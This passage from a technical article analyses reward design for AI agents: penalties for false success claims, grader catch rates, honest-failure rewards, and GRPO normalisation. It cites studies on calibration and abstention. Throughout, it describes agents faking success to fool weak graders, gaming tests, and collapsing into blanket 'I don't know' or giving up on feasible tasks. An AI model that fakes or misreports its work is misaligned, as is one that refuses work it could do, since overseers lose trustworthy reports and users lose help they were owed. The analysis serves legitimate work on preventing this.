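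A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The September 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The bug fix corresponds to a target of 0.80 and the refund to 0.95. Georgia Tech announced a *Nature* article by the same four researchers who wrote the preprint, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

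The idea has a long history in school exams. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT among the tests that have deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. Candidates often know how confident they need to be for guessing to be better than leaving a blank.

Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* and calculate the penalty from it, and they accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. A designer who has estimated the loss *D* instead derives the threshold from that loss. If the grader is imperfect, the penalty must be higher than *t*/(1 − *t*). At a catch rate of 0.8, for example, a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 4 instead of 3.

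They also argue that the instructions should state the confidence target, because one policy is then best for every target, which is to answer whenever confidence exceeds it. If the target is hidden, a cautious model scores better under some targets and a bold one under others. Similarly, an agent that handles both bug fixes and refunds can't follow a separate threshold for each unless it knows which one applies. It could learn this from the type of task or from the instructions.

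### Announcing the payoffs in a prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow such a rule when they only read about it. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It also asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had been right to hold back.

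These payoffs imply a threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. On PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, all three models answered fewer questions and got a smaller share of their answers wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers, plain question | Questions answered with I-CALM | Wrong answers with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 45% | 52% |

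A model that judged its chances correctly and answered only when they were above 70% would get at most 30% of its answers wrong, but none of the three models achieved this.

The models' sensitivity to the numbers was also weak. Zong and colleagues varied the payoff for "I don't know" in a version of the prompt without the principles. For GPT-5 mini, with a wrong answer still at −1, the results were:

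| Payoff for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 40.0% |

Adding the five principles at a payoff of 0.4 lowered the share of questions answered to 56%, a much bigger change than the one from raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. When the penalty for a wrong answer was raised from 1 to 100, which puts the threshold above 0.99, the model still answered 69% of questions and got 42% of those wrong.

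Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also changed little, which fits the algebra. But this is weak support for the algebra, because a model whose responses depend little on the numbers would show the same result.

The experiment involved no training, so the payoffs were only text that the models read. It can't show how a model would behave after thousands of episodes in which wrong claims lowered its reward. It does suggest that writing a threshold into the prompt is no substitute for training with a penalty.

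### Checking before reporting

An agent that is unsure whether it succeeded can often check, unlike a model answering a trivia question from memory. The coding agent can try to reproduce the original fault, and the support agent can look up the payment.

Suppose that a check costs *k*, in the same units as the reward, and shows for certain whether the work succeeded. After checking, the agent claims success if the work succeeded and reports failure if it didn't, so it earns on average

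*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *k*

Subtracting the average reward for claiming without a check, *p* − (1 − *p*)*D*, shows that checking pays better when

(1 − *p*)(*h* + *D*) > *k*

With *D* = 4, *h* = 0 and *k* = 0.05, the agent should claim success without checking only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 98.75%, or about 99.7% for the refund. If *p* is below *k*/(1 − *h*), here 5%, reporting failure right away is better than checking. Between those limits, the agent should check first. The threshold of 0.80 therefore matters mainly when no good check exists or *k* is large.

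A pass-or-fail reward gives no such reason to check. The table compares average rewards for an agent with a 90% chance of success, assuming a catch rate of 0.8 and the same check.

| Reward scheme | Claim without checking | Check, then report honestly | Check, then claim success regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deterrence minimum (*P* = 0.25) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
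| Loss tracking (*P* = 5.25) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the agent loses 0.05 by checking its work and another 0.02 by reporting the result honestly. Even with a perfect grader, checking would lower its reward from 0.90 to 0.85. The deterrence minimum also fails to encourage checking. It makes a false claim worth the same as a failure report, so the agent gains nothing by finding out whether it succeeded.

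Pass-or-fail rewards can still encourage checks that lead to repairs. Suppose that a second attempt reduces the reward by 0.1 and works 60% of the time. An agent that finds a failure can try again and claim success whatever happens, which earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.58. Claiming success immediately earns 0.2. Finding the failure therefore adds 0.38 to the expected reward, so checking is worthwhile when *p* is below about 87%. This could explain why an agent would learn to run tests and still report success after its last attempt fails.

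A penalty can make easy checks worthwhile even if it doesn't scale with the loss. With *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, a false claim earns −0.6 on average, and checking is worthwhile whenever *p* is below about 92%. Where reliable checks are available, a moderate penalty therefore provides much of the benefit of a larger one. The larger penalty matters most when the agent is almost sure it succeeded, and for work it can't check.

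Real checks also miss things. If a check finds a share *s* of failures and never rejects good work, it is worth adding to a blind claim when *s*(1 − *p*)(*h* + *D*) exceeds *k*. But passing it may not make the agent sure enough to claim. Take a repair with a 60% chance of working and a test suite that detects half of all faulty repairs. After the tests pass, the chance of success is

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

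The chance that the fix works is still below 0.80, so the agent should look for a better test or say that the fix is unconfirmed. A test that detects 70% of faulty fixes would raise the chance to 0.83, which is enough.

The cost *k* should reflect what the check costs the principal. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026), agents reviewed proposed code changes and reported how likely each change was to be correct. An ordinary review cost $0.23, and one that searched for bugs cost $0.52. For a bug fix worth $50, the more expensive review has a *k* of about 0.01. If training deducts much more than that for each extra step, it discourages checks that the principal would be willing to pay for.

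### When confidence is a poor guide

Confidence is calibrated if work that an agent considers 80% likely to succeed does succeed about 80% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents are a long way from this. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, and asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
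|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewing copies could read the code but not run it, so agents that can test their work may do better. Newer models may also do better.

Training can correct an agent that is merely overconfident, because the reward depends on whether a claim of success is true, however sure the agent was. If only 35% of the claims an agent makes at "90% confidence" are true, they earn 0.35 − 0.65 × 4 = −2.25 each on average, and training makes such claims rarer. Underconfidence is harder to correct. An agent that reports failure earns *h* whether or not its work succeeded, so it never learns from the reward that claiming success would have earned more.

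The low AUROC values are a more serious problem because they mean the predictions barely distinguished successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit the observed outcomes, which cut the average gap between predicted and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. This kind of adjustment lowers the estimates overall but leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help the agent tell which tasks it solved.

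As an extreme case, suppose an agent solves 35 out of 100 tasks and assigns each a 35% chance of success. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average. But with *D* = 4, claiming success on all of them would earn 35 − 65 × 4 = −225 points, so its best policy is to report failure on all 100, including the 35 it solved. A larger penalty can't improve that result. A reliable check that deducted 0.05 points per task would let the agent claim success on only the 35 it solved and earn 35 − 5 = 30 points.

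Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks the change could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates of success by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it was no better at telling them apart.

Another option is to train the agent's stated confidence directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to finish the task. The reward included the term

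1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average of this term is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70. A claim-or-report reward only teaches the agent to judge whether its chance of success is above or below one threshold. A stated probability lets the principal set a different threshold for each kind of task, such as 0.80 for bug fixes and 0.95 for refunds.

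In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and outcome from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Most of the improvement came from the model recognising which tasks it would fail. The model still had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is what an agent needs to do when it reports on finished work. Each version of the reward had only one training run in the live environment. Also, an agent that has finished its work has more evidence than one that has just begun.

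Agents may also have useful information that their stated confidence leaves out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success on Bash, SQL and Python tasks better from the internal activations of three models than from measures based on the text the models produced. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trained a simple separate model to estimate the chance of success from the record of a whole episode, and this model beat the comparison methods on eight benchmarks. A designer could use such an estimate to decide which finished tasks need another check before the agent reports.

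## Setting the reward for an honest failure report

The examples so far have set the honest-failure reward *h* to 0 or 0.2. An agent can collect *h* without doing any work, so if *h* is too high, giving up can earn more on average than trying, even when *h* is below the reward of 1 for success.

### What the report is worth to the principal

An honest failure report keeps people from relying on work that doesn't exist. It also lets them give the task to someone else, who may not have to search for the fault.

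Avoiding reliance is usually worth far more than the rest, but the loss-tracking penalty already accounts for it. *D* measures how much worse a false claim is than an honest report, so also raising *h* to reflect the avoided loss would count that loss twice. The chance to give the task to someone else doesn't justify a positive *h* either, because even a one-line "not done" provides that chance, and that plain report is the zero point of the scale.

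Useful information beyond that line can justify a positive *h*. Suppose the coding agent can't fix the bug but reports which input triggers it and which two repairs failed. If this saves the next developer six minutes, the information is worth $10, or 0.2 of the value of a working fix. Or suppose the support agent reports that the refund failed because the customer's card had expired. If this saves a colleague two minutes, the information is worth $1, which is also 0.2 of the value of a real refund.

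An agent that tried nothing can still write that two repairs failed, so the grader should check the report against the tool records before awarding *h*. An invented attempt should receive the penalty if it could lead the next developer to skip a repair that would have worked.

### The upper limit

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *e* what the attempt costs the agent, for example through a deduction for time or computing. An agent that gives up at once and says so earns *h*. An agent that tries and then reports the result honestly earns on average

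*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*)*h* − *e*

Trying pays better when

*q*(1 − *h*) > *e*

*h* < 1 − *e*/*q*

With *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.25, *h* must be below 0.6. The limit falls quickly for harder tasks. At *q* = 0.125 it is 0.2, and at *q* = 0.1 no positive *h* is low enough. A designer should therefore calculate the limit for the hardest tasks the agent should attempt, not for the average task.

By the same condition, an agent attempts a task only if *q* is above *e*/(1 − *h*). For the principal, an attempt is worthwhile whenever *q* is above *e*, provided that *e* matches the real cost. For example, *e* is 0.1 if an attempt at the $50 bug fix uses $5 of computing. The two rules agree at *h* = 0, and any higher *h* makes the agent skip some worthwhile tasks.

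To see how much this matters, take 100 tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with *e* = 0.1 and an agent that judges each chance correctly:

| *h* | Agent tries only if *q* is above | Principal's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 40.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 40.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 40.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 39.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 |

A small *h* reduces the principal's gain very little here because the skipped tasks were barely worth trying. But if the tasks were harder, each with a 20% chance of success, an agent with *h* = 0.6 would try none of them, and the principal would lose an average gain of 0.1 per task. An agent that underestimates its chances would also skip more tasks than the table shows.

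If training deducts nothing for effort, *e* is 0, and trying gives a higher average reward than reporting failure without trying, as long as *h* is below 1. But the advantage can be as small as 0.025, as it is with *q* = 0.25 and *h* = 0.9. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small, and the agent could end up reporting failure on nearly every task.

False alarms lower the limit on *h* further. If they reduce the average reward for a true claim to *A*, the limit becomes *A* − *e*/*q*. For the refund with the weak grader and a penalty of 19, *A* was 0.60, so at *q* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.1 the limit drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

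### Raising *h* or raising the penalty

An honest failure report earns *h* − (1 − *d*) + *dP* more than a fake. A designer can widen this gap by raising either *h* or *P*, but the two affect the incentive to work differently. The table assumes no false alarms and uses *d* = 0.8, *q* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.1.

| *P* | *h* | Advantage of an honest report over a fake | Advantage of trying over giving up |
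|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.30 | −0.025 |

Raising *P* by 0.5 discourages faking exactly as much as raising *h* by 0.4, but only the higher *h* makes giving up more attractive.

When there are false alarms, a higher penalty also makes trying less attractive, because some true claims are penalized. But for the same effect on faking, raising the penalty reduces the incentive to try only *f*/*d* times as much as raising *h* does. At the rates in the audit example (*d* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.026), that is about 3% as much.

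The penalty is therefore normally the better tool against faking. For ordinary tasks, *h* = 0 is a sensible default, with up to about 0.2 for a report whose useful details the grader has confirmed. A higher *h* is easier to justify when the grader rarely catches fakes. At a catch rate of 0.1, raising *h* by 0.2 has the same average effect on faking as raising *P* by 2. Raising *h* also gives the agent a much steadier signal, because every honest report earns the extra reward, while only one fake in ten incurs the penalty.

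### Paying people for bad news

Employers face a similar problem with staff who know a project is going badly. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a worker who chooses how hard to work, then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to a manager. The manager can cancel the project or let it run.

In the best contract, a worker who warns of a likely failure earns more than one whose project fails without warning, but less than one whose project succeeds. For an agent, this corresponds to an *h* between −*D* and 1.

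If the manager's response to a warning never changes the outcome, honest warnings cost nothing extra, and pay can depend on the outcome alone. The bonus for success has to equal the extra cost of working hard divided by the resulting increase in the chance of success. If hard work costs 0.1 and raises the chance from 0 to 0.25, the bonus is 0.4. With a reward of 1 for success, this leaves at most 0.6 for failure, the same limit as before.

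When a manager cancels a project after an honest warning, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. The manager therefore learns less about how hard the worker tried and has to pay more to motivate hard work. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the manager should commit in advance to continuing some projects that will probably lose money.

An agent that stops early creates the same difficulty, because the grader can't tell an impossible task from one the agent was unsure about. A designer could follow the economists' advice by making the agent continue in, say, one in ten of the training episodes where it wants to stop. If many of those attempts succeed, the agent is giving up too easily and *h* may be too high. Other attempts at the same task also provide evidence, since a task solved in 4 out of 16 attempts was not impossible.

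In the model, a worker's pay can't fall below a minimum, so the manager has little room to punish an unannounced failure. But a designer in training can make the penalty as large as false alarms permit, and so has less need for a high *h*.

### What published training schemes pay

Developers have set very different rewards for honest failure. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of two coding models. An episode earns 1 if the task's checks pass and 0 if they fail, but an agent that stops before a minimum number of tool calls earns −0.1, whatever it reports. Poolside set the minimum to discourage agents from giving up before verifying a solution.

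An agent that quickly recognises and reports that it can't do a task therefore earns −0.1. If it instead makes a few more tool calls and then falsely claims success, it earns 0 if the tests catch the fault and 1 if they miss it. At a catch rate of 0.8, the false claim earns 0.2 on average, which is 0.3 more than the early honest report. The deterrence minimum for such a report rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but the scheme doesn't penalise false claims.

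The deduction makes more sense given the training tasks. Poolside dropped every task that the starting model had never solved in earlier attempts, so few of the remaining tasks can have been impossible, and stopping early was usually a mistake. The agent will therefore have had little practice at recognizing when to stop early, which may be the right decision in real use.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained a small customer-service model with tools that sometimes fail. In some episodes the agent can recover by retrying, in others it has to switch to another tool, and in others every route is blocked and it should hand the case to a person. A completed task earns up to 1, and an incomplete one earns up to 0.3 for the required actions the agent carried out. Correctly handing over an impossible case earns nothing extra, because Chen and colleagues feared that rewarding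 this would teach the model to stop too soon.

The model's prompt told it to hand over only after exhausting the alternatives. It handed over 23.7% of episodes before the impossible ones were introduced and 33.3% in later phases. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that it handed over the right ones. The share could have risen simply because more of the episodes were impossible.

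In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues at IBM (2026) did the opposite and gave a reward of 1.0 for making no tool call when no available tool fitted the request, and 0 for making any call. Such cases made up 1,122 of the 13,517 training examples, or about 8%. On the other examples, perfect tool use earned 1.3, so correctly making no call earned 77% as much.

The three schemes compare as follows:

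| Scheme | Success | Honest stop on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Poolside | 1 | −0.1 if early, otherwise 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 1 | Up to 0.3, for required actions carried out |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | Up to 1.3 | 1.0 if the agent made no tool call, otherwise 0 |

The high reward for holding back did not visibly make IBM's models give up on ordinary tasks. All four models scored at least as well as before on each of three tool-use benchmarks. On tasks where a needed function was missing, the smallest model's score rose from 14% to 29%. The cause is uncertain, because the training data also included 1,500 examples about asking for clarification, and there was no experiment without the reward for holding back.

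None of these rewards depends on whether the agent's final message is true. Under IBM's scheme, a support agent without a refund tool could claim to have issued a refund, make no tool call and still earn the full reward of 1.0. A designer who copies the scheme should also check whether the message is true.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should follow, how well it followed them, and any uncertainties. A reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. A news summary, *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat*, quotes OpenAI as saying that honestly admitting to a hacked test raises the model's reward.

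A separate reward for honesty has an advantage over a high *h*, because an agent that succeeds can earn it too. If an honest account earns *b* after success and failure alike, trying pays better when

*q*(1 + *b*) + (1 − *q*)*b* − *e* > *b*

The terms with *b* cancel and leave *q* > *e*, so the bonus doesn't make giving up more attractive.

However, if the answer and the confession are scored entirely separately, an agent that fools the grader with a fake keeps the point even if it confesses afterwards. The agent then has a reason to confess but no reason to stop faking. The confession also has to reach the person relying on the work, because it doesn't help a customer who reads only that the refund is on its way.

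A designer can avoid the first problem by withholding both the bonus and the point for success when the grader flags a report. This scheme is equivalent to a penalty of *b* with *h* = 0, because the only difference is that every reward is *b* higher.

### Paying only when failure was unavoidable

A designer who knows that a task is impossible can give a large reward for an honest failure report on that task and none for failure reports on other tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, a method that creates impossible tasks automatically. It runs several agents on a solvable task and removes the tools that every successful run used, which should make the task impossible. If the task were to issue a refund, for example, every successful run would use the payment tool, so FeasiGen would remove it.

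The method produced 1,036 impossible tasks from four existing collections. Human checkers examined 283 of them and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. Cheng and colleagues used the tasks to test models, not to train them. When asked to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early.

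Paying *h* only on impossible tasks removes the problem of the upper limit. Suppose that a share *s* of the training tasks are impossible, that the agent can't tell which ones before trying, and that an honest failure report earns *H* on those and 0 on the rest. Giving up at once earns *sH* on average. Trying, and then reporting honestly, earns

(1 − *s*)*q* + *sH* − *e*

Trying is the better choice when (1 − *s*)*q* > *e*. *H* drops out of the condition because an agent that tries an impossible task and fails still receives it. The designer can therefore set *H* as high as 1, although a reward of 0.7 on every task made giving up the better choice in the earlier table. Chen and colleagues could have used this approach, since they knew which of their episodes were impossible.

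Even when *H* is high, the agent should have to provide some evidence to receive it. The designer knows which tool is missing and can give the reward only if the report correctly identifies the obstacle. Otherwise, an agent that gives up on every task would receive *H* on the impossible ones by luck.

### How many impossible tasks to include

The condition for trying also requires the share of impossible tasks to be below 1 − *e*/*q*. With *e* = 0.1, the limit is 60% if the other tasks have a 25% chance of success, but only 20% if they have a 12.5% chance. Above that limit, an agent that can't tell which tasks are impossible does better by not trying.

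Impossible episodes make up well below 60% of the published training mixes. Chen and colleagues started with none, then raised the share to 10% and finally 25%. IBM used about 8%. Neither team tested which share works best.

With too few impossible tasks, the agent also rarely gets to practise reporting failure honestly. Chen and colleagues used 16 tasks per training step. If 10% of tasks were impossible, about one step in five would contain none of them, compared with one in a hundred at 25%. A share between 10% and 25% therefore seems a reasonable starting point, nearer 10% if many of the solvable tasks are hard.

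The mix should also include the solvable task that each impossible one was made from. If every refund task in training lacked a payment tool, the agent could learn to report failure whenever a customer mentions a refund. When training includes both versions, the agent has to check whether it has a working payment tool.

FeasiGen removes a tool completely, so the agent can tell that it is missing by reading the list of tools. In real use, the tool is often on the list but fails when called, as in Chen and colleagues' blocked episodes. Including both kinds of failure would teach the agent to check the list and to try the tool before giving up.

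About one in twenty FeasiGen tasks is still solvable, so the grader should check the outcome before treating a success claim as false. Models may also answer correctly without the missing tools by remembering public test questions. Cheng and colleagues report many such cases, but their count for each model equals the number of tasks on which that model failed to stop, so it is unclear how many of the answers were correct.

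FeasiGen works only when the agent has a fixed set of tools. It suits refund tasks better than bug fixes, because a coding agent with a command line can often find or write a substitute for a missing tool. For bug fixes, a designer could leave out source code needed for the repair or set contradictory requirements. One of OpenAI's tests of confessions asked for a script that takes essentially no time to run.

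An agent can recognise that a constructed task like these is impossible more easily than it can tell that a repair fails on one untested input. It may learn to admit that a tool is missing and still claim that a doubtful repair works. On ordinary tasks like the repair, *h* stays at or near 0, so honest reporting depends mainly on the penalty.

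## Putting the penalty into reinforcement learning

The formulas so far compare average rewards, but training procedures often rescale each reward before using it. GRPO, introduced in the first section, turns every reward into a score relative to other attempts at the same task. This can erase most of the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9, so a penalty calculated from those formulas may not have the effect its designer expects.

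### How group comparison rescales the rewards

The standard version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in the earlier example, and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The further a score is above or below zero, the more strongly training reinforces or discourages the behaviour in that attempt.

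Suppose that, of four attempts at a refund, one issues the refund and says so, two falsely claim to have issued it and get caught, and one honestly reports failure, earning *h* = 0. At a penalty of 1, the rewards have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. At a penalty of 9, the mean is −4.25 and the standard deviation is 4.76.

| Attempt | Reward, *P* = 1 | Score | Reward, *P* = 9 | Score |
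|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.10 |
| False claim, caught (each of two) | −1 | −0.90 | −9 | −1.00 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.89 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 hardly changes the score of the false claims, but mainly raises the score of the honest failure, from one fifth to four fifths of the score for success. Training then reinforces giving up almost as strongly as issuing the refund, even though one attempt showed that the refund was possible.

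### When the size of the penalty cancels out

In a group that contains only caught false claims and honest failures, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the scores. With two of each, the rewards are −*P*, −*P*, 0 and 0, the mean is −*P*/2 and the standard deviation is *P*/2. The false claims score −1 and the honest reports score +1, whether *P* is 0.25 or 199.

When the grader misses some fakes, the scores depend partly on *P* again, but not if fakes are rare. Suppose that one of eight attempts at an impossible task is a fake and the other seven are honest. The fake scores √7 ≈ 2.65 if the grader misses it and −2.65 if the grader catches it. Its average score is therefore 2.65 × (1 − 2*d*), which doesn't depend on *P*. The table compares this with a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

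| Catch rate | Penalty | Average score of a lone fake, without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 (deterrence minimum) | 0 | −1.59 |
| 0.8 | 5.25 (loss tracking, bug fix) | −3.5 | −1.59 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 (deterrence minimum) | 0 | +0.53 |
| 0.4 | 11.5 (loss tracking, bug fix) | −3.5 | +0.53 |

With the division, training discourages rare fakes only if the grader catches more than half of them. At a catch rate of 0.4, even an enormous penalty leaves the only fake in a group with a positive average score. But in groups with two or more fakes, the penalty of 11.5 favours honesty. If the agent fakes independently on each attempt, the two effects balance when about one attempt in six is a fake, so training would reduce faking only to roughly that level.

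The division can also favour honesty. In another version of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, an honest answer earned its larger reward only if it came with a valid proof, rather than at random. One of their models gave valid proofs 77% of the time. Without the division, the honest reward has to be about 1.3 times the false one for training to favour honesty. With the division, they calculate that any honest reward larger than the false one would be enough. The effect differs because honest answers usually succeeded in those puzzles, whereas fakes usually succeed with a weak grader.

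### Leaving out the division

Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division, which keeps the deterrence minimum and the confidence threshold at the values from the earlier formulas. But without the division, rare large penalties cause very large updates.

Suppose that seven of eight attempts really issue a refund and one gives up and says so. The average reward is 0.875, so giving up scores −0.875 without the division. If the grader wrongly flags one of the seven true claims and applies the refund's penalty of 24, the average falls to −2.25. Giving up then scores +2.25, the flagged claim scores −21.75, and the other six true claims score +3.25 each. The scores of the seven true claims add up to −2.25, so this training step makes giving up more frequent.

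With a false alarm rate of 2%, about 13% of such groups contain at least one false alarm. Without dividing by the standard deviation, training still favors doing the work on average, but one group with a false alarm cancels the effect of more than two groups without one. With the division, giving up scores −2.65 in a group without a false alarm and only +0.27 in a group with one. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore greatly reduces the damage from false alarms, but it also makes the size of the penalty nearly irrelevant.

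Reward clipping is another way to limit large updates, and it changes the incentives even more directly. If the training code cuts every reward to a range of −1 to 1, a penalty of 24 becomes a penalty of 1. At a catch rate of 0.8, a false refund claim then earns −0.6 on average instead of −19. Dividing all the rewards by 24 before clipping avoids this, since a flagged claim then earns −1 and a true success 0.04. (GRPO also has a clipping step of its own, but that one limits how much a single update can change the probability of the agent's words and doesn't alter the rewards.)

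### Three-valued rewards for answering questions

The most direct tests of penalties in GRPO use models that answer factual or mathematical questions. Correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" each get a different reward.

*TruthRL*, first released in September 2025, used rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, with the standard division. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was trained on questions from the CRAG collection, with retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 48.8% of test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Training with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong. The table shows the results when wrong answers earned −1 and the reward for "I don't know" varied.

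| Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*TruthRL* concludes that 0 is the best of the three, partly because of how it measures success. Its score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives the two equal weight. If a wrong answer counted four times as much as a correct one, as a false claim does in the bug-fix example, the model trained with 0.5 would do best, losing about 13 points per 100 questions, while the model trained with 0 would lose about 21.

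*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward for two smaller models, which answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer again earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The second column gives the confidence threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct | "I don't know" | Qwen-3-4B: correct | "I don't know" |
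|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The thresholds largely explain why the Granite model collapsed into saying "I don't know" to everything. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right, just below the threshold of 0.5. The Qwen model got 67.5% right and didn't collapse at a reward of 0 or 0.3. The Granite model's collapse is therefore not necessarily a failure of training. At a reward of 0.3, saying "I don't know" to every question earns 30 points per 100. Answering only the 21 questions the model still attempted at a reward of 0, and saying "I don't know" to the rest, would have earned about 33. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

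A reward that works for one kind of task may lead a model to say "I don't know" almost every time on another. Jha and colleagues also trained the Granite model on competition mathematics, after first teaching it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. It then said so 44% of the time when the reward for doing so was −0.5, and 96% of the time when the reward was 0.

### Why a fixed reward can end in giving up

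*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the collapse happens during training. It trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the *TruthRL* rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. "I don't know" quickly became more frequent, and correct answers became rarer. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon said "I don't know" to everything. Every attempt in a group then earned the same reward, so all the scores were zero and learning stopped.

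They traced this to groups that contained wrong answers and "I don't know" but no correct answer. In such a group, "I don't know" always gets a positive score, and these groups were the most common kind that affected how often the model abstained. A smaller penalty for wrong answers wouldn't have helped because, as described earlier, the size of the penalty cancels out in these groups, so any penalty above zero pushes the model equally hard toward abstaining.

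Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one attempt is correct, "I don't know" earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, it earns +1. Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. In the second, all questions use the group-dependent reward. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

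| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The model trained with KARL gets more questions right than the one trained with the fixed reward, but it also gets more wrong. If a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the fixed-reward model is better, so its caution would be an advantage at a *D* of 4 or 19.

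In *TruthRL*, correct answers became more frequent under the same fixed reward, which seems to conflict with these results. But in its tests without retrieved documents, Llama's share of correct answers on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7% and Qwen's from 30.6% to 24.9%, probably because harder questions produce more groups without a correct answer.

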